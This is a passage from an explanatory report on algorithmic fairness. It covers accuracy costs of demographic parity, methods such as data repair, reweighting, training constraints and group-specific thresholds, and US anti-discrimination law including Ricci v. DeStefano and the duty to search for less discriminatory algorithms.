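Several studies have found that developers can greatly narrow a gap in selection rates at little cost. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31% for men and 11% for women. As they put more weight on hiding a person's sex from the model, the results changed as follows:

| Weight on hiding sex | Gap in selection rates | Overall error rate |
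|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

Removing most of the gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the last 0.4 points of the gap lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points, although some of that loss may come from the training method rather than from parity.

*FAIRPLAI* (2025) compared ordinary models with models trained under fairness constraints on five datasets. Accuracy differed by at most six percentage points and was identical on the AIDS and diabetes datasets.

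Losses can be small because a developer can often reduce the gap in selection rates without making the model less accurate. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models on census and mortgage data, changing only random details such as which records each model learned from. The gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. A developer could therefore pick the model with the smallest gap and lose little accuracy. The main exception was one type of model trained on mortgage data, for which that choice might reduce accuracy by about 5%.

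This kind of slack may be smaller in practice. Hays and colleagues drew samples of 3,000 records and expect models trained on more data to vary less. Lenders may have millions of records. Even the model with the smallest gap may still have unequal selection rates.

Lenders already accept some loss in performance when they look for less discriminatory alternatives. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), one recurring standard is that an alternative should perform within one or two percentage points of the existing model. In the hiring example, the best equal-rate rule would meet that standard, since it makes 21 more errors than the original tool among 2,000 applicants, or about one percentage point. Lowering only group B's threshold would exceed the limit because it adds about three points.

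Some evidence against a trade-off concerns a different kind of fairness. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million US property sales and the homes' tax assessments. In their simulations, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. But they defined fairness as not overtaxing cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, which perfectly accurate assessments would achieve. Perfectly accurate predictions can still produce unequal selection rates, so the result does not apply to demographic parity.

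### Large losses and disputed outcomes

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, measured a much larger loss on COMPAS data. When they brought the gap in selection rates close to zero, accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and by 4.51% for everyone else. But their model predicted the COMPAS risk rating, not whether a person reoffended. Black people received the favourable low-risk rating much less often than others, so any model with equal rates had to disagree with many of those ratings.

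They also checked both models' predictions against a follow-up record of who reoffended. Their counts of false positives and false negatives add up to 321 errors for the ordinary model and 424 for the model with nearly equal rates. The model with nearly equal rates therefore still made more errors when measured against recorded reoffending.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this record is biased too, because it depends on arrests. They cite survey data in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some predictions that look like errors in a model with equal selection rates are correct about conduct.

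In the hiring example, such bias overstates the accuracy lost by equalizing selection rates. Suppose, as before, that past recruiters overlooked 100 qualified people in group B, and that the tool scores them like unqualified applicants. Group B's true base rate is then 40%, and the minimum sum of the error rates falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Lowering group B's threshold appears to add 64 errors, but the increase is about 38 when the overlooked people are counted as qualified.

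Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier mortgage study, by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, that cut the gap in approval rates from 17.40 to 1.46 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall, but by almost 15 points for Black applicants and almost 2 for others. The model learned from lenders' past approvals and denials, so lower accuracy meant more disagreement with those lenders, not necessarily more defaults. Khern-am-nuai and Zou had found racial bias in the lenders' decisions.

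The objection is weaker against the estimated 9% increase in violent crime in Broward County, which was based only on arrests for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for such offences matched what victims reported. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that racial differences in violent crime do not persist once researchers account for poverty, neighbourhood and policing. But how much parity increases violent crime depends on the groups' actual base rates, before any such adjustment, so their reply does not show that there would be no increase in Broward County.

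## Methods for detecting and removing unequal selection rates

A developer can narrow a gap in selection rates before training by changing the data (pre-processing), during training by adding a fairness requirement (in-processing), or after training by changing how scores become decisions (post-processing). Feldman and colleagues devised a test that checks, before anyone builds a model, whether a dataset contains enough information about people's groups to produce a large gap.

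### Testing a dataset

Removing race or sex from a dataset does not prevent unequal selection rates, because other facts, such as where a person lives, may reveal the missing attribute. Feldman and colleagues therefore try to predict each person's group from the remaining data. If the best predictor does little better than chance, no classifier that uses only those data can select the groups at very unequal rates.

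They measure the predictor's performance by its balanced error rate (BER), which is the average of its error rates in the two groups:

BER = ½ [P(guess A | G = B) + P(guess B | G = A)]

A perfect predictor has a balanced error rate of 0, and a coin toss has one of ½. Averaging the error rates of the two groups matters when one group is small. If 95% of applicants belong to group A, a predictor that always guesses "A" is wrong about only 5% of people, but its balanced error rate is still ½ because it is wrong about no one in group A and everyone in group B.

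To find out how high the balanced error rate must be, suppose a hiring tool selects a share β of group B and has a disparate impact ratio of exactly 0.8. It then selects β/0.8, or 1.25β, of group A. Someone who saw only the tool's decisions could guess that everyone selected belongs to group A and everyone rejected belongs to group B. That guess is wrong for the share β of group B that the tool selected and for the share 1 − 1.25β of group A that it rejected, so

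BER = ½ [β + (1 − 1.25β)] = ½ − β/8

A lower ratio would make the guesses more accurate. Any tool that selects a share β of group B and has a ratio of 0.8 or less can therefore be used to predict group membership with a balanced error rate of at most ½ − β/8. If no predictor can achieve that error rate, no tool that selects a share β of group B can have a ratio of 0.8 or less.

If β, the share of group B selected, is 0.3, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.0375 = 0.4625. A tool with a selection ratio of 0.8 would then select 30% of group B and 37.5% of group A. Guessing that everyone selected is in group A and everyone else is in group B would be wrong for 30% of group B and 62.5% of group A, which gives a balanced error rate of 0.4625. If the best predictor of group membership has a balanced error rate of 0.48, the dataset passes because its error rate is above the threshold.

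### Why the test weakens when few people are selected

The dataset in that example passes only for tools that select at least a certain share of group B. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, prove that the balanced error rate limits the difference between selection rates, which can be at most 1 − 2 × BER. With a balanced error rate of 0.48, the difference is at most 4 percentage points. That is a small part of a selection rate of 30% but a large part of one of 5%:

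| Group B selected (β) | Most of group A that could be selected | Lowest possible ratio | BER needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 0.88 | 0.4625 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.71 | 0.4875 |
| 5% | 9% | 0.56 | 0.4938 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.4988 |

For very selective jobs, the tester would have to show that even the best predictor of group membership does almost no better than a coin toss. Feldman and colleagues estimate β, the disadvantaged group's selection rate, from the outcomes recorded in the data, so a dataset that passes at β = 0.3 may still be unsafe for a later tool that selects far fewer people. They also point out that an employer could make discrimination harder to detect by interviewing many people from the disadvantaged group without hiring them, which lowers β.

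McNamara and colleagues show that a guarantee about the ratio of selection rates depends on the profile that most strongly predicts group membership, not on an average across profiles. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and a share η of the applicants with a certain profile belong to group A. If a tool selected all the applicants with that profile and no others, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's would be (1 − η)/η. To keep the ratio at 0.8 or above for every possible tool, no more than about 56% of the applicants with any given profile could belong to the same group.

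The test also depends on finding the best predictor. A weak one makes the data look safer than they are, and McNamara and colleagues warn that a company might have an incentive to use one. Feldman and colleagues checked their own test by training three kinds of classifier on 21 versions of each of three datasets. When a dataset passed, the classifiers' ratios were almost always above 0.8, and the few exceptions were very close to the threshold.

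### Repairing the data

If a dataset fails the test, Feldman and colleagues change its values so that they no longer reveal people's groups. For each numerical attribute, such as a test score, the developer does the following:

1. Rank people within their own group.
2. Find the value at each rank in every group, such as the score at the 90th percentile for women and for men.
3. Take the median of those values across the groups.
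4. Give that median to everyone at that rank.

With two groups, the median is the midpoint. In an invented example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman two standard deviations above her group's mean scores 750, and a man two standard deviations above his scores 500. The repair gives both of them the midpoint, 625. (Feldman and colleagues call two standard deviations above the mean the 95th percentile, but on a bell curve it is nearer the 98th.) After the repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

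The repair keeps people in the same order within each group, so an employer can still tell stronger from weaker applicants of the same sex. It also does not change the recorded outcomes, so a model can still learn to predict them.

For a single score, full repair has the same effect as setting a separate cutoff for each group. If an employer selects everyone with a repaired score of at least 500, men need an original score of about 417 and women need about 583. These cutoffs make sense if a man with 500 and a woman with 750 are equally able and their scores differ because of the test or their schooling. If the original scores measure ability accurately, the repair discards useful information.

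Feldman and colleagues compare their method to the Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. The law ranks students within their school, which correlates with race, instead of within their racial group.

The method handles only values with a natural order. It also repairs each attribute separately, so combinations of attributes can still reveal a person's group. Suppose half of each group scores high on each of two tests. In group A the same people score high on both, while in group B everyone who scores high on one scores low on the other. The method would leave both tests unchanged, because each test's scores have the same distribution in both groups. But an employer that requires high scores on both tests would select half of group A and nobody from group B.

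### Partial repair

A developer who wants to keep more of the original information can move each value only part of the way:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

Here λ runs from 0, for no repair, to 1, for full repair. At λ = 0.5, the woman's score of 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. If the scores follow bell curves and the employer selects everyone with at least 500, the selection rates are roughly as follows:

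| λ | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 2% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 16% | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 33% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 1.00 |

These groups start so far apart that the employer needs about nine-tenths of the full repair to reach a ratio of 0.8. Feldman and colleagues also tried a version that moves each person's value through the list of values found at their rank in the different groups, instead of along the number line. This version can change the order of people within a group, but it performed about as well in their experiments.

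### Results on three datasets

Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on the following data:

| Dataset | People | Groups | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | Women and men | Earning more than $50,000 a year |
| German credit | 1,000 | Younger and older people, divided at age 25 | Good credit |
| Ricci | 118 | Non-white and white firefighters | Scoring at least 70% on a promotion exam |

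All three datasets began with a ratio below 0.8, and the repair raised all three ratios above that threshold. How much usefulness the data lost varied widely. Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the outcome, so a coin toss scores 50%. Full repair lowered this score from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data and from about 72% to 50% on the German data, which left the German data useless for predicting credit. The age split may have contributed, since Feldman and colleagues chose it as a potential worst case after an earlier study had found the most discrimination with that split.

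The Ricci data come from the promotion exam in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. They don't include how well the firefighters would have done in the higher job, so Feldman and colleagues treated the original pass/fail results as correct. This makes the unrepaired scores 100% accurate by definition, and any change in who passes counts as an error. The experiment shows that the repair can equalize pass rates, but not whether it would lead to worse promotions.

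On the Adult data, repairing for race and sex together reduced predictive performance about as much as the more harmful of the two separate repairs. Feldman and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dataset, which left enough people in each combined group. They also report higher accuracy than earlier methods at any given level of fairness on the Adult and German data. Some of that advantage may come from the classifier, because their ordinary logistic regression did much better on unrepaired data than the logistic regression used in the earlier comparison.

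### Reweighting and relabelling

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders's pre-processing methods instead change how much each training example counts or what outcome it records, leaving applicants' characteristics unchanged.

In reweighting, each person's weight is the number of people there would be with the same group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the earlier hiring example, 800 of the 2,000 applicants are qualified, so each group of 1,000 would have 400 qualified members:

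| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Group A, unqualified | 500 | 600 | 1.20 |
| Group B, qualified | 300 | 400 | 1.33 |
| Group B, unqualified | 700 | 600 | 0.86 |

With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 40%. Relabelling reaches the same base rate by changing outcomes. A preliminary model ranks the applicants, and the developer then marks the 100 lowest-ranked qualified people in group A as unqualified and the 100 highest-ranked unqualified people in group B as qualified.

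Reweighting the training data to equalize base rates across groups does not guarantee equal selection rates. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, a model that predicts qualification perfectly will select those same percentages, whatever the weights. Reweighting makes a difference only where the model's predictions are uncertain.

Balancing the training data can also hide discrimination. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used data from an experiment in which researchers sent employers about 40,000 invented CVs with comparable skills but different ages. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of middle-aged and older ones. Sariola and colleagues deleted rejected older applicants at random from the training data until the callback rates were equal, then trained classifiers to select the top 16% of applicants.

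The employers' actual decisions were biased, so Sariola and colleagues corrected the test data for the estimated effect of age. On the corrected data, one classifier's false positive rate was 4 percentage points higher for younger applicants, and a neural network's was almost 10 points higher. Measured against the uncorrected decisions, the first classifier had seemed to favour older applicants slightly, with a false positive rate 3 points higher for them.

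The study's own method relabels the people whose callback probably depended most on their age, and it reduced the 4-point gap to about 2 points. The researchers tested it on data they had corrected in the same way, which favours it. Because the study measured false positive rates rather than selection rates, its main lesson for demographic parity is that removing people at random does not correct the decisions about the people who remain.

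### Constraints during training

Training normally looks for the model with the fewest or least serious errors, and in-processing adds a limit on unfairness to that search. Selection rates are hard to limit directly because they jump whenever someone crosses the cutoff. In 2017, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues instead limited a smoother quantity, the covariance between people's group and their distance above or below the cutoff. When there are two groups, keeping this covariance close to zero makes their average distances nearly equal.

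Groups with equal average scores can still have unequal selection rates. Suppose the average applicant in each group is one point below the cutoff, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The model would select 16% of the first group and 31% of the second, a ratio of about 0.5.

The reductions method, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), works with the selection rates themselves. It turns one hard problem into a series of ordinary training runs. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes it as a loop between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor:

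1. The learner trains a classifier on weighted examples. Each weight reflects how a decision about that person would affect both accuracy and the fairness requirement.
2. The auditor checks the classifier and increases the penalty for whichever requirement it violates most.

If the first classifier selects too few people from group B, for example, the next round penalizes rejecting members of group B more heavily. After many rounds, the method picks one of the classifiers at random for each decision, so two applicants with identical characteristics can get different answers.

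The developer sets a limit on how far each group's selection rate may be from the overall rate. If the limit is one percentage point, two groups' rates can differ by up to two points, because one can be a point above the overall rate and the other a point below. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on methods for reducing bias, lists this guarantee for a version in AIF360 and notes that this version works with any model that gives yes-or-no predictions.

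The method can also reproduce the weights that Kamiran and Calders designed for demographic parity, but only when its target is equalized odds.

### Adjustment after training

Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold, as in the two-threshold rules described earlier. This suits an employer that buys a hiring tool and cannot retrain it, because the employer needs only the applicants' scores and groups.

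In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's version of this method on 21 combinations of model and dataset. In 14 of them, the gap between the highest and lowest groups' selection rates was originally more than 20 percentage points, and the adjustment narrowed it in nine of those. On law school data, one model's gap in predicted bar passage fell from 35 points to 3, and the ratio of minority to majority rates rose from 0.64 to 0.96. In four combinations the original gap was below 5 points, and the adjustment widened it in three of those. The largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

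Most of the failures with large gaps were measurement problems caused by very small groups. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these groups often had the highest or lowest rate. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the method narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

The remaining failure came from choosing thresholds on the model's training data. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its scores on those records did not reliably predict its scores for new people. On data about students' grades, the adjustment increased the gap from 24 points to 36. When Narla chose the thresholds on records held back from training, the gap fell to less than one point.

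An adjustment can also produce a good ratio while causing harm. One model of loan defaults flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Narla's adjusted thresholds brought the ratio to 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate. Parity may not account for all of this increase, because the new thresholds also gave more weight to catching defaults than the original model did.

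### When each method needs to know people's groups

| Method | During development | For each new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Certification test | Yes | No |
| Data repair | Yes | Yes, to find the applicant's rank within the group |
| Reweighting or relabelling | Yes | No |
| Constraint during training | Yes | No |
| Separate thresholds | Yes, to set the thresholds | Yes |

The right-hand column matters because many employers and lenders do not know every applicant's race, and using race in a decision may count as disparate treatment.

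McNamara and colleagues suggest dividing the work between organisations. A credit bureau could transform applicants' data so that the data reveal little about the sensitive attribute, and give a bank only the transformed version. A regulator would check the bureau's fairness guarantee. The bank could then build any model it liked without handling the sensitive attribute.

### How the methods perform when applicants change

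Equal selection rates in the development data may not last. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the case where base rates change but the mix of characteristics among qualified people and among unqualified people in each group stays the same. True positive and false positive rates then don't change, so a tool that satisfies equalized odds continues to do so. Selection rates do change, because they also depend on base rates.

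In the hiring example, the base rates were 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and lowering group B's threshold produced a selection rate of 50% in both groups. If both base rates later became 40%, the same thresholds would select 44% of group A and 56% of group B, for a ratio of 0.79. The adjustment would create a disparity against group A, since without it the tool would select 44% of each group. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a tool that is better than chance can keep demographic parity after base rates change only if both groups' selection rates rise or fall by the same amount.

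An employer can restore equal selection rates by resetting the thresholds, even before learning who was qualified. Asiaee and Aryan simulated two groups whose base rates changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. An unadjusted model had a selection-rate gap of 10.6 points. Choosing thresholds to equalize the rates reduced the gap to 2.3 points, and their full method, which also estimates the new base rates, reduced it to 2.0. The full method lowered accuracy by about 2% and increased the gap in error rates from 3 points to about 15.

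Real populations also differ in ways that this model leaves out. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trained models on census data from California to predict income and tested them in 11 other states. They set the same fairness tolerance, 0.01, for every method except the unconstrained model:

| Method | Average gap in selection rates by race | Accuracy |
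|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 12.2 points | 75.1% |
| Reductions | 7.9 points | 76.0% |
| Post-processing | 4.0 points | 75.3% |
| Taturyan and colleagues' method | 5.2 points | 76.4% |
| Shifty, an earlier method for changing populations | 0.6 points | 65.1% |

The reductions method was supposed to keep the gap within 2 points, but the gap in the new states was about 8 points. Post-processing did better on average but varied more from run to run. Unlike ordinary separate thresholds, the version in this comparison can be applied without knowing each new person's group. Shifty nearly eliminated the gap, but in the worst state its overall selection rate was 40 points from the intended level.

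Taturyan and colleagues combine models trained on different mixes of the groups to keep the overall selection rate steady wherever the models are used. Their method came closest to that goal, with an error of 1.5 points in the worst state, compared with 6.9 for post-processing. An employer with a fixed number of interviews might value a steady rate as much as a smaller gap between groups.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, trained models on artificial records generated from real data, with random noise added to protect privacy. Here too, post-processing performed well, giving the most stable balance between fairness and accuracy. Reweighting reliably improved fairness, especially on measures based on selection rates, but often reduced accuracy. The reductions method preserved accuracy but narrowed the gaps between groups less.

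An employer using any of these methods can recalculate selection rates for each new batch of applicants. Narla proposes a monitor that tracks the gap in selection rates across batches instead of judging each batch alone. It adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds 11 percentage points and raises an alert once the total passes 10 points. A steady gap of 13 points would trigger an alert at the sixth batch. In simulations, the monitor flagged nine of the 21 adjusted models almost immediately, because their gaps had never fallen below 10 points. It flagged five others seven or eight batches after their gaps began to widen.

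## Whether correcting disparate impact requires treating groups differently

Every method described so far for equalizing selection rates uses group membership at some stage, even if only while the developer builds the model. An employer that uses race to avoid a disparate impact may commit disparate treatment, which Title VII also forbids. US courts have not settled how far a developer may take race into account when building a model.

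### Ricci v. DeStefano

The leading case on this conflict is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain:

| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
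| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1.00 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

All four minority ratios are well below four-fifths. The results were even more unequal among the top scorers. The city charter required New Haven to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers, so only ten candidates were eligible for the eight lieutenant posts. All ten were white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain posts.

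Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The civil service board split 2–2, with one member recused, so it did not approve the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued the city.

The firefighters won 5–4. A lower court had reasoned that the city treated everyone alike because it threw out everyone's results and promoted nobody. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, rejected that reasoning. He wrote that the city had discarded the results because the higher scorers were white, and that its wish to avoid a disparate impact lawsuit did not change that.

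The Court held that an employer may take race-based action of this kind only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates alone did not meet that standard. The city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller adverse effect, and the Court found no strong evidence of either. It thought that letting employers act on a good-faith fear of liability would amount to a "*de facto* quota system".

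Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024) note in *Facets of Disparate Impact* that once New Haven discarded the exams, every group had the same promotion rate, zero, yet the Court found discrimination. They propose an index that subtracts each group's base rate from its selection rate and then compares the groups, so that rejecting qualified people counts against a decision-maker even if it rejects everyone. In their simplified version of the case, the index is −0.06 if the city uses the exam and 0.22 if it discards it. But these values depend on treating the exam as a nearly perfect record of who was qualified, which the firefighters who opposed it disputed.

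The Court allowed some attention to race. It said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's exam consultants had deliberately included a disproportionate number of minority firefighters when they studied the jobs, and the Court described this with approval. It objected to changing the rules after candidates had studied for months and taken the exam.

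A developer who compares several models on past data before anyone applies is arguably still designing the test. But an employer that scores its applicants, sees a selection-rate ratio of 0.54 and then switches to another model is in much the same position as New Haven.

### The ban on adjusting scores

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII. It also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and from using different cutoffs for different groups. If a hiring algorithm counts as such a test, the ban rules out separate thresholds. It probably rules out data repair too, at least when the repaired attribute is a test score, because the repaired score depends on the applicant's group.

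It is less clear how far the ban reaches into training. A model trained under a fairness constraint applies one formula to everybody, and during training there are no applicants' scores to adjust. But *Ricci* shows that a rule can violate the ban even if it applies to everyone. New Haven argued that it could have rounded scores to the nearest whole number and ranked candidates with the same rounded score equally, which would have brought four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate into contention. The Court said that adopting this rule after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have been an unlawful adjustment. It said that changing the weights of the written and oral exams from 60/40 to 30/70 could well have been unlawful too.

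A training algorithm also chooses weights. A challenger could therefore compare a fairness constraint to New Haven's reweighting, and the developer could reply that the constraint came before the test. The ban applies only to employment, not lending, though fair-lending law separately prohibits disparate treatment.

### Using groups only in training

Training constraints use group membership only during training, so the finished model never sees an applicant's group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that such methods are worse than openly giving each group its own threshold.

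Lipton and colleagues argue partly on grounds of accuracy. The most accurate way to reach any given selection rates usually requires a separate threshold for each group, and they prove that a model without access to group membership can at best match the accuracy of those thresholds.

Lipton and colleagues also object to how these models close the gap. A model that can't see a person's group has to rely on facts correlated with it. If those facts reveal everyone's group, a flexible enough model can reproduce separate thresholds exactly while formally ignoring race or sex. They see no reason for the law to treat such a model more leniently than one that uses race or sex openly. Developers would also have an incentive to collect facts that predict group membership but not job performance.

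If the other facts only partly reveal people's groups, the model can harm members of the group it is supposed to help. In the earlier example of Menon and Williamson's threshold formula, someone who seemed 80% likely to belong to group A faced a threshold of 0.62 instead of 0.5. Some people who look like members of group A actually belong to group B. If one of them has a 55% chance of being qualified, they would be accepted without the correction but rejected with it.

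Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and a candidate with about ten years had a 50% chance of being hired. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so employers had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring, and women had longer hair on average. Zafar's covariance method nearly equalized the hiring rates, mostly by rewarding long hair. Compared with the old rule, it newly rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and newly accepted some long-haired men.

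No employer would knowingly use hair length, but the same thing happened with data on real applicants. Lipton and colleagues took records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science, where men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates. They simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, then trained a model with the same method. The applicants' other data predicted their sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the method changed the decisions for 43 applicants in the test data from admission to rejection, and 5 of them were women.

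*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the model in the admissions experiment favoured applicants to fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated fields such as machine learning. It therefore put women who wanted to study machine learning at a disadvantage.

Separate thresholds did better in the admissions data. The ordinary model's ratio was 0.71, and the group-blind method could raise it no further than 0.78. Separate thresholds could bring it to about 1 with accuracy less than one percentage point below that of the group-blind method. Lipton and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five public datasets, setting the thresholds so that accuracy matched the group-blind method's:

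| Predicted outcome | Ordinary model | Groups used only in training | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Response to marketing | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee leaving | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer leaving | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The figures are ratios of the rates at which the model predicted each outcome. Default is an unfavourable prediction, so the default row does not show a ratio of loan approvals. On the same data, the group-blind method also cut accuracy from 82% to 74%, so the thresholds had only a low accuracy to match.

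Separate thresholds also preserve the ranking of people within each group, and an employer that only lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold harms nobody in that group. In US hiring, however, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids separate thresholds more plainly than any other remedy. The results are a good reason to distrust group-blind corrections, but they do not give an employer a lawful substitute.

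### Whether choosing a model by its racial effects is disparate treatment

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in college admissions. Some lawyers think the ruling also prevents developers from considering race when they build models. Black, Koepke and colleagues disagree in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). They argue that the Court objected to using race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants, whereas a developer who compares the racial effects of two models makes no decision about any individual. They regard such comparisons as pursuing equity by neutral means, which courts have long allowed.

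They also note that the decision rested on the Equal Protection Clause, which does not bind private companies directly. That point is weaker than it looks, because the Court applied the constitutional standard through Title VI to Harvard, a private university that accepts federal money.

In a concurring opinion in *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia had already rejected the distinction between individual decisions and general rules. He wrote that an employer that avoids a quota but designs its hiring practices to reach the same result still discriminates intentionally, "just one step up the chain". The Office of Legal Counsel relied on this solo opinion in 2026.

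The *Ricci* majority allowed employers to design fair tests, which supports Black and colleagues' defence better than their point about individuals does, because New Haven also made no decision based on any individual's race and still lost. Black and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to equalize selection rates "may raise legal concerns". Their defence protects a developer who builds several models without using race and then compares them, but it offers less protection to one who uses the reductions method, which penalizes unequal selection rates during training.

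### Searching among equally accurate models

The comparison is worth making because developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In the hiring example, the original tool made 400 errors among 2,000 applicants. Another model could make the same number while selecting the two groups at the same rate:

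| | Original tool | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: qualified people rejected | 100 | 130 |
| Group A: unqualified people selected | 100 | 70 |
| Group A: total selected | 500 | 440 |
| Group B: qualified people rejected | 60 | 30 |
| Group B: unqualified people selected | 140 | 170 |
| Group B: total selected | 380 | 440 |
| All errors | 400 | 400 |

The employer could not get this result by moving thresholds on the original scores. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, selecting 440 people from each group that way would produce about 430 errors. The employer would need a model that uses different information or combines the same information differently.

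Black and colleagues use the term "less discriminatory algorithm" for a model that performs as well as another but has a smaller gap in selection rates. They argue that one almost always exists, and that a company cannot call its model "necessary" if it could have found an equally good, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. They would therefore require the company to show that it searched, instead of leaving the search to the person suing. The company has the data, and its developers already test many versions to find the most accurate one, so recording each version's selection rates would add little work.

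This would shift a burden that courts usually place on plaintiffs, but it has some precedent. In the years after *Griggs*, several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial effect. The Uniform Guidelines likewise made a reasonable search for alternatives part of validating a test.

The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its machine-learning model, and the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. The monitor then tried different combinations of the model's inputs and settings. It counted any model within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own performance measure as equally good, and several such models had smaller gaps in approval rates. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its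 models." The search had taken most of two years, even with the company's cooperation, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

### How far a search can go

A company might defend its model by arguing that unequal base rates make the gap unavoidable. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that this defence works only for very accurate models. They measure a model's usefulness as

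U = t − kf

where t and f are its true positive and false positive rates across all applicants and k is the weight given to false positives. If group A has the higher base rate, some rule with equal selection rates is at least as useful as the company's model whenever U is no greater than

U* = 1 − min(n_A/n₊, k × n_B/n₋) × (p_A − p_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, and p_A and p_B are the base rates. In the hiring example there are 800 qualified and 1,200 unqualified applicants, so setting k to 1.5 makes every error count equally. The limit is then 1 − 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.75, and the original tool scores far below it, at 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Equal selection rates would necessarily make a tool worse only if it made fewer than 200 errors, half as many as the original. The same minimum of 200 errors follows from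 Zhao and Gordon's proof.

The theorem covers every possible way of sorting the applicants, including rules that nobody could learn from data. Laufer and colleagues warn that it therefore doesn't guarantee a usable alternative. The claim that less discriminatory models almost always exist is safer for small improvements than for large ones.

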